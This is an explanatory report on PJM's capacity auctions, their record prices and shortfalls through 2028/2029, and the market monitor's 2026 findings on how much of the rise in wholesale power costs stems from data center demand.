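# Why power supply in the PJM grid region lags data center demand through 2028

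## How PJM buys power supply for future years

PJM Interconnection runs the high-voltage grid and wholesale electricity markets in 13 eastern and midwestern US states and Washington, DC, a region of more than 67 million people according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle's *PJM capacity auction signals higher electricity costs in 2026* (2025). Its auctions for future power supply have produced record prices since 2024, but little new supply has appeared. New power plants and expansions of existing ones made up only 524.7 of the 138,317.8 megawatts (MW) that PJM bought in July 2026, or about 0.4%, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

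### What PJM controls

PJM owns no power plants and cannot order anyone to build one. It decides which plants run from hour to hour, and it studies proposed plants before they connect to the grid. Its market rules are in a tariff filed with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which must accept any changes.

*An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi et al., 2026), a study for New Jersey's utility regulator, explains that the Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales. The Act leaves power plants, local wires and retail sales to the states, which therefore decide on sites, permits and retail rates. A high price in a PJM auction can make a plant worth building, but the developer still needs a state's permission.

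States are also limited in how they can pay developers to build plants. In 2011, New Jersey's legislature doubted that PJM's auctions would ever pay for new plants, so it directed the state's utilities to sign contracts for 2,000 MW of new capacity at prices fixed for 15 years. The plants had to win a place in PJM's auction, and the utilities' customers would cover any gap between the auction price and the contract price. Federal courts struck the program down because it amounted to setting a wholesale price, which only FERC may do. In 2016 the Supreme Court rejected a similar program in Maryland, but it left states free to support plants in ways that don't depend on their success in the auction. Neither the states nor PJM can do everything needed to bring in new supply, and in April 2026 a FERC commissioner wrote that "PJM market price signals cannot do the job alone".

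### Energy, capacity and transmission

A power bill combines several costs that the wholesale system separates. Energy is the electricity generators sell by the megawatt-hour. Capacity is a commitment to produce power or cut consumption when the grid needs it. Sellers of capacity earn a daily payment for each megawatt, whether or not the plant runs that day, and PJM can fine them if they fail to perform in an emergency. Transmission charges pay for the high-voltage lines. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, notes that these wholesale costs are only part of what a household pays. The bill also covers the local utility's own wires.

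PJM pays for capacity separately because energy sales may not bring in enough money to keep open a plant that the grid needs only on the worst days of the year, let alone to build one. The industry calls this the "missing money" problem. PJM first tried to solve it in 1999 with a market that sold capacity one day at a time, but prices stayed near zero, too low for anyone to finance a plant.

The current auctions replaced that market in 2007. New Jersey's regulators objected at the time that a price that changes every year would still be too uncertain to finance new plants, but FERC rejected the objection. In May 2026, PJM took a similar view to New Jersey's, acknowledging that one-year price commitments were not bringing in enough supply.

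### How much PJM sets out to buy

PJM's main capacity auction, the Base Residual Auction ("base auction"), covers one delivery year, from June 1 to May 31. PJM buys capacity on behalf of the companies that serve retail customers and bills each company for its share.

The calculation starts from a forecast of peak demand. PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) lists that forecast as 165,953.5 MW for 2028/2029. PJM's forecasters work from weather records, economic growth and trends in appliance use, then add the large new customers that utilities report, which is how most data centers enter the forecast.

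PJM wants a reserve on top of the peak because plants break down and forecasts can be wrong. The reserve target (officially the Installed Reserve Margin) is 20% for 2028/2029, measured in installed capacity, which is the rated maximum output of the plants. The target comes from an old industry standard that supply should fall short of demand on no more than one day in ten years, on average. To turn this standard into a percentage, PJM simulates 40,300 years of operation using 31 years of weather history, and adjusts the reserve until supply falls short on an average of 0.1 days a year (Lahvis et al.).

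Plants with the same rated output can differ in how much power they supply when the grid needs it most. Gas plants can lose their fuel supply in a winter storm, batteries run down, and solar panels produce nothing at night. PJM therefore buys and sells accredited capacity, which is installed capacity reduced to what a plant is likely to contribute when the risk of a shortage is highest. To rate a type of plant, PJM adds some of it to a simulated grid, measures how much unmet demand falls, and compares that with the effect of adding a hypothetical plant that never fails. If 100 MW of batteries reduce unmet demand as much as 70 MW of the hypothetical plant, the batteries get a rating of 70%.

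Take a gas plant with 1,000 MW of installed capacity, of the combined-cycle type, which uses the exhaust heat of its gas turbine to make more electricity. With the 78% rating in PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction*, its owner can sell 780 MW. The rating drops to 75% in PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction*, so a year later the owner of the very same plant has 30 MW less to sell. Other types differ far more:

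| 1,000 MW of installed capacity | Accredited capacity, 2028/2029 | Accredited capacity, 2029/2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 960 MW | 960 MW |
| Gas, combined cycle | 780 MW | 750 MW |
| Gas turbine, gas only | 670 MW | 590 MW |
| Battery, 4 hours | 590 MW | 570 MW |
| Solar, panels that follow the sun | 100 MW | 70 MW |

The market monitor and several states dispute parts of this method, but every quantity in the auction depends on it, including the total that PJM tries to buy. PJM calls that total the reliability requirement. A peak of 165,953.5 MW plus 20% comes to about 199,144 MW of installed capacity. The average rating across PJM's whole fleet is about 78.3%, and 1.20 times that average gives a single factor of 0.9401. Hence:

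165,953.5 MW × 0.9401 = 156,013 MW

The requirement is 6% lower than peak demand, but PJM still plans to serve the whole peak. The requirement counts each plant at its rating, which measures how much a little more of that type of plant would add in the riskiest hours. Those aren't necessarily the hours of highest demand, so a plant with a 78% rating may well run at full output on the day of the peak.

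The requirement can move differently from demand because PJM revises the ratings for each auction. Between the 2027/2028 and 2028/2029 auctions, the peak forecast rose by 1,375 MW and the requirement by 3,613 MW, mostly because the fleet's average rating went up. PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) shows the reverse for 2029/2030, with the peak forecast rising by 5,963 MW and the requirement by only 2,699 MW. In both years, the change in the requirement is therefore a poor measure of growth in data center demand.

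### Offers, the demand curve and the price

Sellers then submit offers, each with a quantity of accredited capacity and the lowest price the seller would accept. Owners of most existing plants have to offer them, since otherwise a large company could hold back one plant to raise the price for its others. PJM extended this rule to wind, solar and batteries in 2025. Customers who sell a promise to cut their consumption, known as demand response, can still choose whether to offer. Some utilities stay outside the auction and cover their customers' whole requirement with plants they own or have under contract. PJM subtracts their share from what it needs to buy.

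There is no crowd of bidders on the buying side. Most households pay a retail rate that shields them from wholesale prices during a shortage, so they have no reason to say what reliability is worth to them. PJM draws a demand curve in their place. Its height depends on two estimates for a new gas turbine: C, the income per megawatt-day that an investor would need in order to build it, and E, what the turbine could expect to earn from energy and related services. The rule since the 2028/2029 auction is:

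maximum price = the larger of (1.15 × C − 0.75 × E) and (0.2 × C)

The curve stays at this maximum until supply reaches 99% of the reliability requirement. It falls to half the maximum at 101.5% and to zero at 106%. Before 2007, the market had no such slope. PJM required supply equal to 115% of peak demand, and any megawatt beyond that had no value. FERC accepted the slope in 2006 because it expected steadier prices and less incentive for sellers to withhold supply.

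PJM's software accepts offers from the cheapest upward until they meet the demand curve. Every accepted seller gets the price at that point, even one that offered its capacity at a price of zero. Part of the region can have a higher price if the power lines into it can't bring in enough capacity, but in July 2026 a single price applied everywhere.

Defenders of the single price argue that it keeps offers honest, because an owner who asks for more than the plant costs to keep open gains nothing if the offer succeeds and risks losing the sale. But when the price is high enough to attract a new plant, customers also pay it to every old plant that would have stayed open for less. Lahvis and colleagues cite the market monitor's estimate that closing an existing combined-cycle gas plant would have saved its owner about $149 per megawatt-day in 2025. The capacity price for 2025/2026 was $269.92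 per megawatt-day. Paying each seller only what it asked would not necessarily help, because sellers would base their offers on their guess of the highest accepted offer instead of on their costs.

In the July 2026 auction, the accepted offers and the capacity of utilities that supply themselves totaled 149,181.6 MW. This was about 96% of the requirement, a shortfall of 6,831.3 MW. The curve starts to slope down only when supply reaches 99% of the requirement, so the price was the maximum the curve allows.

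### The price cap and floor

A settlement now sets the auction's maximum price in place of the formula. In December 2024, Pennsylvania and its governor, Josh Shapiro, complained to FERC that the maximum then in force could cost customers up to $20.4 billion over two years and get them nothing in return. They argued that developers could not respond to high prices while their projects waited in the interconnection queue, the line of proposed plants that need PJM's approval to connect. PJM settled with Pennsylvania, and FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions and Dismissing Complaint* (2025) accepted a price cap of about $325 per megawatt-day and a floor of about $175 for two delivery years. By PJM's estimate, the limits for 2026/2027 would otherwise have been about $500 and zero, so the settlement lowered the cap and raised the floor by about $175 each. In April 2026, FERC extended both limits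 to the 2028/2029 and 2029/2030 auctions, the American Public Power Association reported.

On the graph, the price cap is a horizontal line that cuts off the upper part of the demand curve. The price floor is a horizontal line that extends to the right indefinitely, so if prices fell to the floor, PJM would buy every megawatt offered below it, however much it already had. Prices have not come close to the floor. People disagree about whether the cap also discourages investors, and PJM concedes that it can.

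The figures underlying both limits are fixed, but the published limits change from year to year because PJM divides those figures by the rating of the gas turbine it uses as its yardstick. The underlying cap is $256.75 per megawatt-day of installed capacity. The published cap was $333.44 for 2027/2028, when the turbine's rating was 77%, and $325.00 for 2028/2029, when it was 79%. For 2029/2030, with a rating of 76%, it will be $337.83. The last two auctions both ended at the cap, so the drop in price from $333.44 to $325.00 came from the turbine's higher rating and was not evidence that the shortage had eased.

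The total value of the July 2026 auction follows from the price and the quantity:

138,317.8 MW × $325 per MW-day × 365 days = $16.4 billion

The same calculation gives about $92.5 million for the year for the 1,000 MW gas plant with 780 MW to sell. Customers will pay a slightly different amount for capacity than the $16.4 billion, because some of their suppliers own plants or signed contracts earlier at other prices.

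### Why the auctions come late

PJM's tariff calls for a base auction in May, three years before the delivery year. The auction's designers assumed most new plants would take about four years to develop, according to S&P_PLACEHOLDER.

*Correction: the source marker in the last sentence is malformed. The sentence should end "according to S&P Global."*

The July 2026 auction came only about 23 months before its delivery year because disputes over the rules had delayed auctions several times. In 2019 FERC ordered PJM to make state-subsidized plants, many of them clean energy, offer at higher prices, and the dispute over that order delayed several auctions. In June 2023 FERC let PJM postpone again while it rewrote other rules. PJM Inside Lines' *FERC Order Delays Capacity Auction To Allow for Consideration of Resource Adequacy* lists the next auction in June 2024 and another every six months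 after that. In September 2024 the Sierra Club and other environmental and consumer groups filed a complaint against the capacity rules, and PJM (2024) asked for a further delay of about six months. FERC agreed that November, according to the American Public Power Association.

PJM has been catching up since. It held the July 2025 auction about 11 months before its delivery year began, and the December 2025 auction about 18 months before. Lahvis and colleagues expect the usual three-year lead to return in May 2027, with the auction for 2030/2031.

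A developer who saw the July 2025 price had less than a year to get a plant running, and PJM told FERC that the short schedule left investors too little time to respond. But the short schedule can't be the whole explanation. In a 2023 dissent, a FERC commissioner argued that connection delays and supply chain problems had already made the four-year assumption obsolete. If so, three years' notice would also be too short.

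### The market monitor

Monitoring Analytics, an independent firm headed by Joseph Bowring, watches PJM's markets for sellers who might push up prices. It publishes its findings and recommends rule changes, but it cannot make them.

The main test for market power in PJM's capacity market removes a seller and the two largest other sellers on paper, then checks whether the remaining supply could meet the need. The market has failed this test in nearly every auction since 2007. PJM buys roughly as much capacity as it needs, so there is rarely enough spare supply to do without three big companies. Failure doesn't prove misconduct, but it does trigger limits on the prices sellers may ask, based on the cost of keeping a plant open minus its expected earnings from energy. In July 2026 the whole region failed, and PJM applied the limits to all existing plants.

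The monitor's disagreements with PJM now extend well beyond seller conduct. Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut from*, reported in November that the monitor and state ratepayer advocates had asked PJM to delay its December auction until it removed data centers from the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

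## Billing records: what the market monitor reported in May 2026

On May 14, 2026, the monitor published its report on the first three months of the year. Wholesale power in PJM cost an average of $136.53 per megawatt-hour (MWh), up 75.5% from $77.78 a year earlier, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026). News reports rounded the increase to 76%, and some attributed all of it to data centers, though the monitor did not.

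### What went up

The monitor divides the total wholesale charges for a period by the electricity customers used. The result, $136.53 per MWh, is about 13.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. This isn't a household's bill, although the headline of Bloomberg's *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (2026) uses the word "bill". The same article quotes ComEd, the largest electric utility in Illinois, which expected a PJM capacity auction to add $2 to $3 a month to the average residential bill.

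Energy made up $42.90 of the $58.75 increase, or 73%. Capacity added $14.21 (24%) and transmission $0.94 (less than 2%). The remaining $0.70 or so came from administration and services that keep the grid stable.

Capacity had the most striking percentage increase, 398%, because it started from less than $4 per MWh. The jump came in June 2025, when the high auction price for 2025/2026 entered bills. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) shows that from then through December, capacity cost customers more each month than transmission did, for the first time since 2019. The May report compared a winter before this increase with a winter after it.

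The percentage has shrunk since then because more of the comparison period falls after June 2025. It was 207% for the first half of 2026 and 138.5% for January through July. Capacity still became more expensive, rising from $16.30 per MWh in July 2025 to $18.09 in July 2026.

### Fuel, overloaded lines and a winter storm

Energy costs rose for different reasons. The monthly figures in the July edition of Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) show how uneven the winter was:

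| 2026 | Energy, $/MWh | Capacity, $/MWh | Transmission, $/MWh | Total, $/MWh | Electricity used, million MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 155.39 | 15.90 | 17.38 | 191.00 | 79.5 |
| February | 82.06 | 17.00 | 18.18 | 119.79 | 69.4 |
| March | 40.38 | 21.21 | 21.25 | 85.14 | 64.3 |
| April | 44.02 | 22.46 | 22.60 | 91.43 | 58.9 |
| May | 45.27 | 22.13 | 22.04 | 91.71 | 62.0 |

The total cost per megawatt-hour fell by more than half between January and March, entirely because energy costs fell. Capacity purchases cost about $1.35 billion in both months, but customers used less electricity in March, so the capacity cost per megawatt-hour rose.

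Monitoring Analytics (2026) first put the January 2026 total at $193.49 and later revised it to $191.00, roughly double the January 2025 total of $92.97. It also reported that January electricity use rose by only 0.8%, so growth in demand from one January to the next, from data centers or anyone else, can't explain much of the increase by itself.

Winter Storm Fern explains a good deal more. The monitor collected records of gas purchases for January 24–31 from 86 companies. They had bought enough gas to run about 55,000 MW of plants around the clock for those eight days. About 69% was next-day gas and 6% was same-day gas, according to the August edition of Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), so the companies bought most of their fuel at market prices as the storm arrived. Owners also ran their oil plants harder, and oil-fired generation rose 43% for the quarter. PJM makes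 extra payments, called uplift, to plants it needs when energy prices don't cover their costs. Uplift was $10.81 per MWh in January and $0.54 in March.

The monitor also breaks down the real-time energy price, a narrower measure than the whole energy bill. This price rose by $35.37 per MWh in the first quarter, from $52.20 to $87.57. Fuel and other consumables accounted for $14.92 of the increase (42%), and penalties for overloaded transmission lines for $9.73 (27.5%). Another $3.56 came from what the monitor classes as market power, mainly sellers asking for more than their costs. Higher emissions costs added $1.26.

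The penalties are preset prices, not fines, that PJM's software applies when the flow on a power line exceeds its limit. PJM's operators may allow this when no plant is in a position to relieve the line. The default price is $2,000 per MWh, and it feeds into what everyone in the affected area pays for energy. PJM can also trigger the penalty early by entering a limit below the line's rating, typically 5% below.

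During the first half of 2026, overloads on 500-kilovolt lines, which are among the largest in the region, rose from 1,865 market intervals to 8,920. Most of them occurred during the storm. In 95% of these cases PJM had lowered the limit. The monitor objects to this practice and judges that when PJM relies on lowered limits, it applies the penalty incorrectly about 94% of the time. By the end of June the penalties had overtaken fuel as the largest cause of higher energy prices, accounting for $9.43 of the $20.79 increase over the first half of 2025.

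Based on the monthly totals, January accounts for about 61% of the quarter's increase in dollars. The storm covered only the last eight days of January, so its share of the 76% increase must be smaller than the month's, unless it affected fuel prices well into February. The average for February and March still rose by about half, from roughly $68 to $103 per MWh. The quarter's increase would therefore have been large even with a mild January, and part of it came from the capacity price that took effect in June 2025.

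### The part the monitor attributes to data centers

Wholesale power cost a total of $114.50 per MWh in the first half of 2026, up 50.3% from $76.16. The monitor estimates that data centers added $11.11 of that, or 9.7%, by raising capacity charges. It gets this figure by recalculating past capacity auctions without any existing or forecast data centers.

The 76% figure compares one winter with the winter before, so it reflects everything that changed between them, including the weather. The $11.11 figure compares the first half of 2026 with a hypothetical version of the same six months in which PJM had bought capacity for everyone except data centers. A cold January raises the first figure but hardly affects the second. A data center that has been running since 2015 counts toward the $11.11, even though it contributes nothing to a year's growth in demand.

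By the monitor's estimate, data centers' effect on capacity charges accounts for somewhat less than 29% of the first-half increase. Dividing $11.11 by the increase of $38.34 gives 29%, but this is slightly too high because the 2025/2026 capacity price already applied in June 2025, so the earlier half-year includes some of the same effect. In the first quarter, all capacity charges together made up 24% of the increase, and other charges made up the remaining 76%.

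Data centers could still be responsible for part of that remainder. Utility Dive (2026) notes that the monitor's estimate leaves out any effect on transmission or on the price of electricity itself. Both effects are plausible. Data centers run through the night and through winter storms, when PJM is already running its most expensive plants and a little more demand can raise the price for everyone. On May 26, 2026, lines in Data Center Alley, the cluster in Northern Virginia, exceeded their limits for several hours, and such overloads raise energy prices through the penalties. The monitor reports the episode but doesn't estimate how much data centers contributed to it.

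Data centers' effect on energy costs could be larger than their effect on capacity costs or much smaller. The billing records show only what customers paid, so estimating the energy effect would require recalculating hourly prices without data centers, similar to how the monitor recalculated the auctions. Transmission costs rose by only $1.06 per MWh in the first half, so new lines for data centers can't yet have added much to the year's increase.

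The Register's *Datacenters slurping juice help drive 75% jump in PJM power prices* (2026) quotes the monitor's May report as calling data center growth "the primary reason" for conditions in the capacity market, which accounts for the smaller part of the price increase. *Bloomberg* made a broader claim, that prices had jumped 76% "due to rampant demand from data centers".

Bloomberg also reported that data centers had increased customers' bills by $13.8 billion through the last two auctions. That amount applies to the two delivery years from June 2026 through May 2028, so none of it was in the bills for January through March 2026, which reflected the auction before those two.

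Later figures have slightly lowered the monitor's estimate of the data center part per megawatt-hour. For January through July, the total was $116.53 per MWh, 46.5% more than a year earlier, and the data center part was $10.48, or 9.0%. In dollars, the data center part rose from about $4.5 billion at the end of June to $5.1 billion at the end of July. It fell per megawatt-hour partly because customers use a lot of electricity in July. Another reason is that the 2026/2027 capacity price took effect in June, and the monitor attributes less of that year's cost to data centers than it did for the year before.

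July was expensive for other reasons. Its total of $124.30 per MWh was the highest since January, and energy made up 70% of it.

### "Not reversible"

The most quoted sentence of the May report had appeared almost verbatim in March, on the first page of Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026): "The price impacts have been very large and are not reversible." The May version, quoted in Marshall's *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices* (2026), differs only in specifying price impacts "on customers".

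The same page of the monitor's March report describes a "significant and irreversible impact that will be paid through May of 2028". Tom's Hardware repeated the word "irreversible" in a May 16 headline, which is preserved in AI Coffee News' *AI data centers trigger massive 'irreversible' 76% electricity price spike* (2026).

The Tom's Hardware headline described the whole rise in wholesale costs as irreversible, but the market monitor had written "not reversible" about capacity auctions. It did so in March, before the 76% figure existed, and the sentence just before that phrase concerns the shortfall, which had grown from 208.7 MW in one auction to 6,516.6 MW in the next. Most of the rise in wholesale costs came from energy, and the rise had already partly reversed by the time the headline appeared, since the total for March was less than half of January's.

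The word is reasonable when applied to the auctions. If a developer cancels a data center after an auction, customers will still pay the auction price, which was based partly on a forecast that included that data center.

The March sentence is also the likeliest origin of the claim that prices will stay high "until at least 2028". The monitor's wording, "through May of 2028", is a billing date and forecasts nothing about the years after it. By May 2026, PJM had held the auctions for every delivery year up to May 31, 2028:

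- The price for 2025/2026 was already in customers' bills.
- The July 2025 auction covered June 2026 through May 2027, at a total cost of about $16.1 billion.
- The December 2025 auction covered June 2027 through May 2028, at a total cost of about $16.4 billion.

The July 2026 auction extended high capacity prices by another year, to May 2029. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs for PJM Customers* also reports the cost of that extension.

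"Until at least 2028" is therefore well supported for capacity, though out of date by a year. But capacity made up only 17% of the wholesale total in the first half of 2026. Energy made up 63.5%, and no auction has fixed its price through 2028. A mild winter with cheap gas could sharply reduce the total even if capacity prices stayed at the cap.

High energy prices in PJM have fallen quickly before. They averaged $73.09 per MWh in 2022 and fell 59% to $30.23 the next year, according to David Gardiner and Associates' *PJM Wholesale Cost Updates Based on IMM Data* (2026), a compilation of the monitor's figures for state consumer advocates. Capacity costs have also fallen, though more slowly, from $14.02 per MWh in 2018 to $3.65 in 2024, before the current run of high prices began.

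The monitor clearly thinks that future prices can still be limited. It warned in March that the effects would grow "unless the issues associated with data center load are addressed", and it proposed making large new data centers wait in a queue until there was enough capacity to serve them.

### PJM's reply

PJM did not dispute the totals. Its spokesperson, Jeff Shields, told Marshall that the prices were "an accurate indication of the tightening supply and demand condition" and that the markets were working correctly. Shields added that PJM recognized the cost to consumers and was responding by extending the limits on capacity prices, approving new transmission lines and reforming its market rules.

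The monitor agrees with some of this. It accepts that supply is tight, and it found that the energy market produced competitive results in the first quarter. Most plants set prices at or near their running costs, although high markups at some plants did affect prices. *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (Monitoring Analytics, November 12, 2026) reports that results were also competitive over the first nine months of 2026.

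PJM and its market monitor disagree about capacity. Joseph Bowring, who heads the monitor, concluded that the three capacity auctions for 2025/2026 through 2027/2028 were not competitive, primarily because of forecast demand from data centers. PJM's view is that a market should produce high prices when demand exceeds supply. The monitor replies that PJM's rules determine which demand is included in the auction. If PJM counts data centers that existing plants can't serve, the price will rise to its maximum for every customer. The monitor believes this transfers wealth from those customers without solving the shortage.

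Supply and demand also only partly explain the energy price. They explain the fuel costs well enough, since gas was expensive during the storm and plants passed the cost on. The overload penalties can reflect a real shortage of room on the lines, but they also depend on PJM, which chooses the size of the penalty and often the limit that triggers it. If the monitor is right about how often PJM misapplies the penalties, some of the winter's increase came from PJM's operating practice, and building more power plants would not have prevented that part.

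## Auction results: how much supply has been offered since 2024

PJM's surplus of power plants was already shrinking when data center demand took off. Between 2011 and 2023, owners closed about 54,000 MW of plants, roughly the size of New York's entire grid, according to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026). Many were old coal plants that had trouble meeting environmental rules and competing with cheap gas. New gas plants replaced them and demand barely grew, so PJM still had more capacity than it needed.

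By PJM's count, installed generating capacity inside the region grew from 191,322 MW for 2018/2019 to 198,727 MW for 2021/2022, then fell by about 12,600 MW to 186,134 MW for 2025/2026. Capacity prices also fell, from $140 per megawatt-day for 2021/2022 to $28.92 for 2024/2025. At the lower price, owners earned about $10,600 a year for each megawatt of accredited capacity, which was little help in paying for repairs to an old plant.

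Some of the surplus came from overstated plant ratings. Until the 2025/2026 auction, PJM rated coal, gas and nuclear plants by how often they broke down on average. That method did not account for the risk of many plants failing at once, for example in a cold snap. PJM now argues that if it had adopted its current ratings earlier, prices might have revealed the coming shortage sooner and brought in investment.

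### Five auctions

| Delivery year | Price, $/MW-day | Accredited capacity bought, MW | Reserve target | Reserve reached | Price × quantity, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/2025 | 28.92 | 147,478.9 | 14.7% | 20.4% | 2.2 |
| 2025/2026 | 269.92 | 135,684.0 | 17.8% | 18.5% | 14.7 |
| 2026/2027 | 329.17 | 134,205.3 | 19.1% | 18.9% | 16.1 |
| 2027/2028 | 333.44 | 134,478.1 | 20.0% | 14.8% | 16.4 |
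| 2028/2029 | 325.00 | 138,317.8 | 20.0% | 14.7% | 16.4 |

The reserve figures include the plants of utilities that supply themselves, but the purchase figures exclude them. For the first two years, the purchase figures include energy efficiency programs, which PJM no longer buys.

The table's reserve targets for two years differ from those in PJM's July 2026 report. For 2024/2025, the table uses 14.7%, from PJM's *2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters*, while the report lists 17.7%. For 2026/2027, the table uses 19.1%, from PJM's *2026/2027 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2025), while the report lists 18.6%. The 18.6% probably comes from the 2024 version of that document, which PJM replaced before the auction.

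### From $28.92 to $269.92

The price rose more than ninefold in the July 2024 auction for 2025/2026. Offers of accredited capacity, excluding energy efficiency, fell by 13,252 MW, according to PJM's *2025/2026 Base Residual Auction Report* (2024). Much of that drop came from a change in accounting. PJM had introduced its current ratings, which credit most plants with fewer megawatts, and had cut the reliability requirement to match, from 164,108 MW to 144,450 MW.

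Installed capacity offered, by contrast, rose by 17,262 MW. This figure is also misleading, because Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, had been supplying its own customers outside the auction and brought both its plants and its customers back in.

The installed capacity of everything eligible to count toward PJM's needs, inside or outside the auction, is a better measure because neither change affects it. That total fell by 6,523.5 MW, of which power plants accounted for about 5,000 MW and demand response for most of the rest.

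PJM also needed more capacity because its forecast of peak demand rose by 3,243 MW and its reserve target rose from 14.7% to 17.8%. On a peak of 153,883 MW, that 3.1-point increase equals about 4,770 MW of installed capacity. PJM later estimated that the new ratings and related rule changes had cut supply by about 2,600 MW.

The effect on the price was so large because PJM had almost no spare offers left. In the 2024/2025 auction, about 8,530 MW of generation and demand response failed to sell, and competition from those sellers kept the price down. In the next auction, only 20.7 MW of year-round capacity failed to sell. The price then depended on where total supply met PJM's demand curve, which is steep near the amount of capacity PJM requires.

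One change, however, would tend to lower the price. *2025/2026 Base Residual Auction Results* (Bresler, 2024), a presentation to state regulators, lists a drop in PJM's estimate of what a new plant needs to earn from capacity, which had been $293 per megawatt-day. That estimate helps set the height of the demand curve.

T&D World's *PJM Interconnection’s Capacity Auction Secures Resources to Meet RTO Reliability Requirement* (2024) attributes the higher prices to retirements, rising demand and the new market rules, with retirements as the main reason for the loss of supply. It is hard to divide the price increase among these causes because, on a steep curve, reversing any one of them could have lowered the price a great deal. Separate estimates of their effects could therefore add up to more than the whole increase.

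Prices were even higher in two zones, at $466.35 in Baltimore Gas and Electric and $444.26 in Dominion. Both zones fell short of their own requirements.

### Three auctions at the cap

The July 2025 auction, for 2026/2027, was the first to end at the price cap. It also brought in the most new capacity of the recent auctions. New plants and upgrades to existing ones totaled 2,669 MW, up from 864 MW a year earlier, according to PJM's *2026/2027 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025).

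Total offers of accredited capacity still fell by 500.5 MW. Gas lost 2,977 MW through retirements and lower ratings. Some of the gains elsewhere came from existing plants, including wind and solar plants that now had to offer their capacity and some plants that PJM pays to stay open past their planned retirement.

Supply and the requirement were almost equal in that auction. PJM's summary puts total supply 139 MW above the requirement but the reserve at 18.9%, slightly below the 19.1% target. The monitor calculated a shortfall of 208.7 MW. PJM's reserve percentage leaves out some of the capacity that self-supplying utilities must hold before selling any surplus, which may explain the difference.

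By December 2025, offers no longer kept pace with PJM's requirement. For 2027/2028, the requirement rose by 6,295 MW and offers by only 956 MW, according to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025). The increase in offers came from a change in how PJM rates demand response. PJM had begun to require demand response to be available in every hour of the year, and raised its rating from 69% to 92%. As a result, accredited demand response offered in the auction grew by 1,768 MW, although the amount before ratings fell slightly. Offers from power plants fell by 812 MW.

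The price cap excluded 809.6 MW of offers, a small part of the supply. PJM doesn't name the plants, but its figures by fuel show about 600 MW of coal and 166 MW of gas offered but not sold. Accepting all 809.6 MW would still have left a shortfall of more than 5,700 MW.

### Two figures for one shortfall

PJM has published two figures for the December 2025 shortfall, 6,623.2 MW and about 6,517 MW. They differ by 106.5 MW of price-responsive demand, meaning customers who commit to use less power automatically when the price rises. The larger figure compares the capacity secured with the full requirement:

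152,400 MW − 145,777 MW ≈ 6,623 MW

PJM then subtracts the price-responsive demand from the requirement, since it doesn't need to buy capacity for consumption that will stop:

6,623.2 MW − 106.5 MW = 6,516.7 MW

Nobody offered price-responsive demand for 2028/2029, so the shortfall of 6,831.3 MW needs no such adjustment. It is about 315 MW larger than the comparable figure of 6,517 MW. Measured in installed capacity, the 2028/2029 shortfall is 8,716 MW.

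PJM (2026) announced in July that these were its first two auctions in which the region as a whole missed its requirement. It added that a shortfall doesn't necessarily mean it will be unable to serve customers. The region would still have a 14.7% reserve, but the risk of shortages would be higher than the one-day-in-ten-years standard allows.

### Where the extra megawatts came from in July 2026

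Sellers offered 139,594.6 MW in July 2026, up 3,447 MW in seven months. Installed capacity offered rose by only 527.6 MW, so most of the increase did not come from new plants responding to high prices.

Accredited capacity averaged 75.9% of installed capacity in the December offers and 77.6% in the July offers. This higher average accounts for about 3,040 MW of the increase in accredited capacity, and additional installed capacity accounts for about 410 MW. Most of the growth therefore came from PJM crediting plants with a larger share of their installed capacity, though changes in the mix of plants also had some effect.

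Owners also held back less of the capacity they were required to offer. The amount held back fell from 1,003.8 MW of installed capacity (809 MW accredited) in December to 278.7 MW (193.4 MW accredited) in July. Without this drop of about 725 MW, total installed capacity offered would have fallen by nearly 200 MW instead of rising.

Owners sometimes fail to offer capacity for reasons other than raising prices. After the July 2025 auction, some sellers told PJM that they had contracts to export their power or hadn't known how to apply for an exemption. Capacity that an owner wrongly fails to offer can't count as PJM capacity for that year, and PJM and the market monitor can refer the case to FERC.

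PJM's figures by fuel cover both the auction and the utilities that supply themselves:

| Accredited capacity secured, MW | 2027/2028 | 2028/2029 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 62,634 | 68,273 | +5,639 |
| Coal | 29,766 | 26,825 | −2,941 |
| Demand response | 7,641 | 7,365 | −277 |
| Wind | 3,526 | 3,413 | −114 |
| Solar | 1,465 | 2,116 | +651 |
| Batteries and hybrid plants | 205 | 478 | +273 |

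*Changes are as PJM lists them and may differ slightly from the rounded totals.*

PJM attributes the rise in gas mainly to higher ratings, coal units that switched to gas, and plants that had sat out the previous auction, rather than to new plants. New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement* puts the conversions at about 2,000 MW. These conversions shift capacity from the coal total to the gas total without adding a plant to the region. They could explain roughly two-thirds of the drop in coal, with retirements accounting for much of the rest.

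Solar and batteries grew from a small base. Solar increased by 651 MW, which PJM says came from new or planned projects. That can't be the full explanation, because new plants and upgrades of every type in the auction totaled only 524.7 MW. Higher ratings or projects belonging to self-supplying utilities may account for the difference.

Demand response fell even though the price was at the cap. PJM also opened the auction for the first time to groups of small local resources, such as generators connected to neighborhood power lines, but received no offers from them.

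Only about 77 MW of year-round capacity went unsold. When PJM reran the auction without the price cap, the result was 77 MW more capacity at a much higher price. The rerun used the offers that sellers had actually made, so it can't show whether other sellers would have made offers if they had expected a higher price.

### New plants and upgrades

Of the 524.7 MW of new supply, 317.1 MW came from new plants and 207.6 MW from upgrades. The total was down from 774.3 MW in December 2025 and was about a fifth of the July 2025 amount.

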